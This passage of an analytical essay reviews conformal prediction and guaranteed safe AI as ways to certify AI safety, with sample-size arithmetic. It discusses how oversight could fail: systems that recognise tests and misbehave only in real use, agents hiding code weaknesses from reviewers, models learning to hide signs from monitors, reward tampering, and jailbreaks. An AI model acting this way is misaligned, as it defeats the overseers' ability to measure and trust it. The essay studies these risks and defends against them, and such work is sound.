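The premise about a trusted judge is easiest to defend for physical machines. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a warning system for drivers. It simulates where the surrounding cars will go and sounds an alarm if one comes too close in the simulation. They calibrated it only on situations that turned out to be unsafe. The judge's task is simple because anyone can measure afterwards how close the cars came.

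Luo and colleagues state that about 30 unsafe situations are enough to limit missed warnings to 5%. At that target, the alarm threshold is the largest predicted distance among the 30. A new unsafe situation gets no warning only if its predicted distance exceeds that threshold, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. This probability is an average over calibration sets. If the situations are independent draws, the chance that a particular set of 30 leads to a miss rate above 5% is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Luo and colleagues don't report this figure, which follows from the beta distribution.

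Their driving tests used about 50 to 70 unsafe situations. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and on one of the two datasets fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm. They also tested a system that warns when a robot's grasp is about to fail. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful grasps. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate was still within the limit, but at least 90% of successful grasps set off the alarm.

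In other tasks, the judge has to know what somebody wanted. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
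2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. Conformal prediction removes the options whose probability is too low.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Calibration used 400 scenarios with known right answers. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and had the right plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed only 76% of the tasks because its arm sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. In another test, with a 75% target, a robot sorting toy food needed help at some point in 92% of trials.

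The guarantee also assumes that the person answers faithfully and that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects. KnowNo's guarantee therefore covers a robot working with a reliable helper. Ren and colleagues aim to reach a chosen success rate with as little help as possible, which they call "uncertainty alignment".

### A property or a rating as the test

Some properties are precise enough for a computer to check. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) calls a model aligned if it has a property the user has chosen. For example, a model that predicts survival from cancer should never predict a longer life just because the disease is at a later stage. The method turns each prediction into an interval. A test then changes only the stage and reports a violation if the interval for the later stage lies entirely above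 the interval for the earlier one. Conformal risk control widens the intervals until the expected rate of violations is at most α.

The result is a band around the model's predictions that probably contains, for nearly all inputs, a function with the desired property. If the test detects a seriously wrong band with probability ρ, calibration produces such a band with probability at most α/ρ. This is because a seriously wrong band adds at least ρ to the expected violation rate, which calibration keeps below α. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the probability of a seriously wrong band is at most 10%.

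Overman and colleagues compared the wrapper with a change to training. They used 9,568 records from a power plant and required the predictions to fall as the exhaust vacuum rose. To compare accuracy, they turned the intervals back into single predictions.

| Model | Tests that found a violation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 10.2 |
| Wrapper, 10% target | 10% | 10.5 |
| Wrapper, 5% target | 5% | 11.4 |
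| Wrapper, 1% target | 1% | 14.5 |
| Constrained in training | 0% | 16.2 |

The wrapper was more accurate at every target, which the researchers describe as fortunate and unexpected, but only the model constrained in training had no violations. The wrapper's violation rates apply to its intervals, so someone who reads only the single predictions doesn't get the same assurance.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings as the standard for toxic language and aims to limit the worst outputs, not only the average. It uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that at the 90% level is the average score of the worst 10% of cases. An automatic scorer and people both rate several replies to each calibration prompt. The method then finds the highest automatic score it can accept while keeping the conditional value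 at risk of the human ratings below a target. In use, the system generates replies until one scores below this threshold.

The method requires no retraining. Its guarantee holds even when the automatic scores differ from human ratings, though the system then has to generate more replies. The main theorem holds only in the limit of large samples, but two other versions work in finite samples and are more conservative. In tests on 10,000 prompts with Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, all three kept the tail score within its target. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity model, and the "automatic" ones from a deliberately biased copy of it, so the experiment didn't test agreement with real people.

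Limiting the average over the worst cases doesn't rule out rare disasters either. Suppose toxicity runs from 0 to 1, and the average over the most toxic tenth of replies must not exceed 0.25. A system that gives the most toxic possible reply to 2.5% of prompts and a harmless reply to the rest would meet that limit, because a quarter of its worst tenth scores 1 and the rest scores 0. Prompt Risk Control, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, can limit similar measures by certifying which instructions to a model keep the risk acceptable. It works for any bounded loss, but people still have to specify that loss.

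Defining that loss is much harder when the task is open-ended. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies labelling correct answers as a bottleneck for free text. Conformal Alignment avoids this bottleneck by comparing each output with a reference answer, but nobody has a reference answer for whether an AI agent has secretly worked against its user. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that even "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally in general.

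If an agent writes a long program with a hidden weakness and the reviewer approves it, the program enters the calibration data as a success. A developer could measure the reviewer's miss rate by planting weaknesses in other programs. This would be a useful test for ordinary mistakes, but an agent trying to deceive the reviewer may choose the kinds of weakness that reviewers overlook. The assumption that the judge can be trusted therefore holds for close calls between cars, roughly holds for toxic replies, and is weakest for deliberate deception.

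### Updates, attacks and systems that recognise a test

Every method above assumes that new cases are like the calibration cases. Kotte tested this assumption by calibrating language models on one dataset and using them on another. The base error was above the target in all 16 transfers, and the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14. Adjusting the threshold after every released answer did no better. A monitor given the true result for every answer, including the withheld ones, correctly certified none of the 16. Adaptive adjustment helped much more with gradual change, cutting the violation rate from 60% to 4% in one test.

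A model update is the easiest change to handle, because the developer knows about it and can recalibrate. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with two other language models, using the scenarios from the kitchen test. Both met the 85% target, but with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, because that model favoured some answer letters over others. New labels for 400 scenarios took only an hour or two, so frequent updates are no obstacle for a system like this, though they would be a serious one if each calibration required a million cases.

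A system can also change its own later inputs. A robot that puts an apple in the wrong bin faces a different table at the next step. KnowNo handles this by treating the whole task as one case and scoring it by the lowest confidence given to the correct action at any step. The same approach could extend to an AI agent that works for several days, but someone would have to check all of that work for each calibration case.

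Attackers make the problem much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Attackers search for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing them from the distribution used for calibration. Even someone who could only draw ordinary prompts would eventually succeed. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure, a thousand attempts produce at least one failure with probability 63%. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, and the average failure rate from calibration is then almost no guide to how often that attacker succeeds.

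The reweighting described for covariate shift can't fix this in general, because nobody knows how much more likely an attacker is to use each prompt. A developer could calibrate on attacks collected by hired testers (red-teamers), but the guarantee would then cover only attacks like theirs, not the more inventive ones that appear later.

A system might also recognise a test from features found only in the test environment, and behave well there. Dalrymple and colleagues call this possibility deceptive alignment. Suppose a system behaves perfectly on 999 calibration cases but misbehaves whenever it detects real use. Conformal risk control would bound its failure rate at one in a thousand, although the real rate could be 100%. Adding calibration cases wouldn't help, because the system would behave well on those too.

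Random audits offer a partial remedy, which follows from exchangeability and doesn't depend on any of these papers. The developer lets the system work as usual, then picks completed cases at random for a judge to score. Because the cases are picked afterwards, the system can't detect which ones will be audited, so they are a fair sample of real use over that period.

Audits don't protect against a system that waits for a later opportunity to cause harm, and they can only detect harm after it happens. They also depend on the judge noticing failures. Even so, the difference between a test set and a random sample of real use seems to matter more here than the choice of conformal method.

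The oversight algorithm in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses Conformal Decision Theory, which limits the average risk over a long sequence of decisions without assumptions about the data, much as adaptive conformal inference does for forecasts. This suits a system that makes many small, visible mistakes. After an irreversible mistake, however, there may be no later decisions in which to bring the average back down.

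### One in a thousand and one in a million

If the judge is reliable and real cases resemble the sample, the remaining premise is that the bound can be small enough to be useful. The next table shows how many labelled cases are needed for three target failure rates, assuming that none of the cases is a failure.

| Target failure rate | Cases for a guarantee on average | Cases for 95% confidence | Failures allowed in ten million uses |
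|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 500,000 |
| One in a thousand | 999 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | 10 |

The second column gives the smallest usable calibration set, 1/α − 1, as before. The third column is for a system whose settings are already fixed, and gives the number of independent cases, n, that it must pass without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below α. A system with a true failure rate of α would pass all n cases with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to make this 5% or less. If the system fails once, the number of cases needed to show a rate below one in a thousand rises from about 3,000 to about 4,740.

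Luo and colleagues compare their method with a standard one that needs log(1/δ)/(2ε²) cases, where ε is the target and 1 − δ the confidence. For a target of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, that is about 1.5 million cases. This comparison overstates the advantage of conformal prediction, because the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare events. The exact calculation gives 2,995 cases for a fixed system with no failures. Conformal prediction's average guarantee still needs fewer cases, but by a factor of three rather than 1,500.

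Labelling a million cases at 100 an hour, the slower KnowNo rate, would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for that if its cases were as easy to judge as KnowNo's. For long tasks, where checking one case takes a day, the same number of cases would take about 4,000 person-years.

The judge would also have to be very accurate. A judge who wrongly reports a failure in one case in 10,000 would produce about 100 false reports in a million cases, and each would need a second review before the developer could say there were no failures. If the judge missed half of all failures, the true failure rate could be twice the certified rate.

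Adding a monitor that detects failures does not by itself remove the need to test a system on a very large number of cases. If a system fails once in a thousand cases and a monitor misses one in a thousand of those failures, harm gets through once in a million cases. The condition Luo and colleagues give for a warning system implies that the monitor needs about 1,000 examples of real failures to guarantee that miss rate, and the system would have to run for about a million cases to produce them. A developer could provoke failures with less effort, but the guarantee would then hold only if the provoked failures resembled the spontaneous ones.

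Dalrymple and colleagues mention another way to reach very low failure rates. If two safety components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two thousand cases, a thousand for each component, could then support a claim of one failure in a million. But independence is hard to establish, because two language models trained on similar text may well overlook the same dangerous request. Proving from samples alone that they don't would again take about a million cases.

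Ten failures in ten million uses would hardly matter if each were a rude reply, but would be intolerable if each were a large chemical accident. An average failure rate is most useful when failures are limited in size, separate from each other and possible to compensate for.

Failures may not be independent of each other. Luo and colleagues point out that a single driver rarely has more than one near-collision, but a company with a large fleet might have many missed warnings at once. They report that the miss rate varied little across 100 random splits of their data, and take this as evidence that failures don't cluster. But they used only one trajectory from each driving scene and shuffled the scenes, which removes most of the clustering that a fleet would show in a snowstorm. Copies of one AI model resemble such a fleet, since a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make all of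 them fail.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues, 17 researchers who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, conclude from the weaknesses of testing that high-stakes systems need another kind of guarantee. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

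- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof or a bound that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The proof may cover every input or limit the probability of a violation. The definition also allows an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, provided the estimate becomes reliable as computation increases, and the use of several possible world models together. Dalrymple and colleagues include earlier proposals by Bengio in the same family.

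They accept that testing can support a numerical claim under the right conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on similar roads. (If failures on different miles are independent, this claim has only about 63% confidence.) But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and then the record no longer applies. A world model could in principle include that reaction.

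The following comparison with conformal wrappers isn't theirs, but it uses their definition.

| | Conformal wrapper | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | A judge's score on sample cases | A mathematical specification |
| Main assumption | New cases are exchangeable with the sample | The world model covers all relevant effects |
| Work required | Labelled cases, which increase as the target falls | A world model, a specification and a proof |
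| Main risk | Shifts, attacks and failures the judge misses | Effects the model or specification leaves out |

Guaranteed safe AI would deal better with attacks and with systems that recognise tests, because a proof for all inputs includes those an attacker would choose. It still requires a definition of harm, and it also requires a sufficiently accurate model of the world. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, a proven failure rate of one in a million doesn't make the overall risk one in a million. The approach seems most practical where the physics is simple and known, and least practical where the outcome depends on how millions of people respond.

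The two approaches can also work together. The driver warning system already has a simple world model, the simulator, and a simple specification, the minimum distance between cars. Conformal prediction corrects for the simulator's errors without requiring proof that the simulator is accurate. The guarantee still holds only on average over situations like the recorded ones, so it doesn't meet the stricter requirement of modelling all relevant future effects.

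### Aims, training and ease of use

Some objections to wrappers concern the system's aims, which a wrapper doesn't change when it selects among outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system can fail to adopt the intended goals even when its developers specify them correctly. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward from human feedback might try to take control of the reward mechanism.

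They use this point to argue for guaranteed safe AI, but it can also support shaping aims in training. A capable system with bad aims has a reason to look for outputs that its filter will wrongly accept, and a more capable system may find more of them. Good aims would remove that reason, even in situations that no calibration set represents.

A developer who has trained a model carefully still needs to measure the remaining failures, and can use a calibrated sample to measure those that people can recognise. Overman and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of neural network, that more data and more parameters don't correct a model trained on systematically biased labels. Better training would lower the failure rate, and so the share of outputs that a wrapper has to withhold.

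The combination has a risk that conformal training mostly avoids. Stutz and colleagues train a classifier to make its sets small, then check it against labels that the classifier cannot influence. If a developer trains a language model to satisfy an automatic monitor, the model may learn to hide the signs that the monitor relies on. Recalibrating with accurate human judgments would restore the guarantee, though the system would then withhold more outputs. If the same monitor supplied the judgments, recalibration would only confirm that the monitor had stopped detecting failures. This suggests keeping at least one reliable test out of training.

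Another view is that alignment theorists should copy the way people use conformal prediction rather than its mathematics. Trying it requires a trained model, a few hundred labelled cases, a chosen coverage percentage and a few lines of code. The main assumption fits in a sentence, and users can test it on their own data. Ren et al., Overman et al. and Chen et al. all present not having to retrain the model as a practical advantage. A similar alignment result would come with working code, a definition of failure, the number of cases to collect, and a way to detect when the assumption no longer holds. This would be worthwhile even for a result that didn't use ranks or thresholds.

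Ease of use can't fully explain why researchers adopted conformal prediction, since clear tutorials existed by 2008 and most of the field ignored them. It can also help misunderstandings spread. Medical researchers have presented average coverage as certainty about individual patients, and "alignment" is even easier to misread. In the papers above, it refers to a robot's rate of asking for help, the shape of a prediction curve and the toxicity of the worst replies. A buyer told only that a model has a 99% "alignment guarantee" can't tell which of these it covers.
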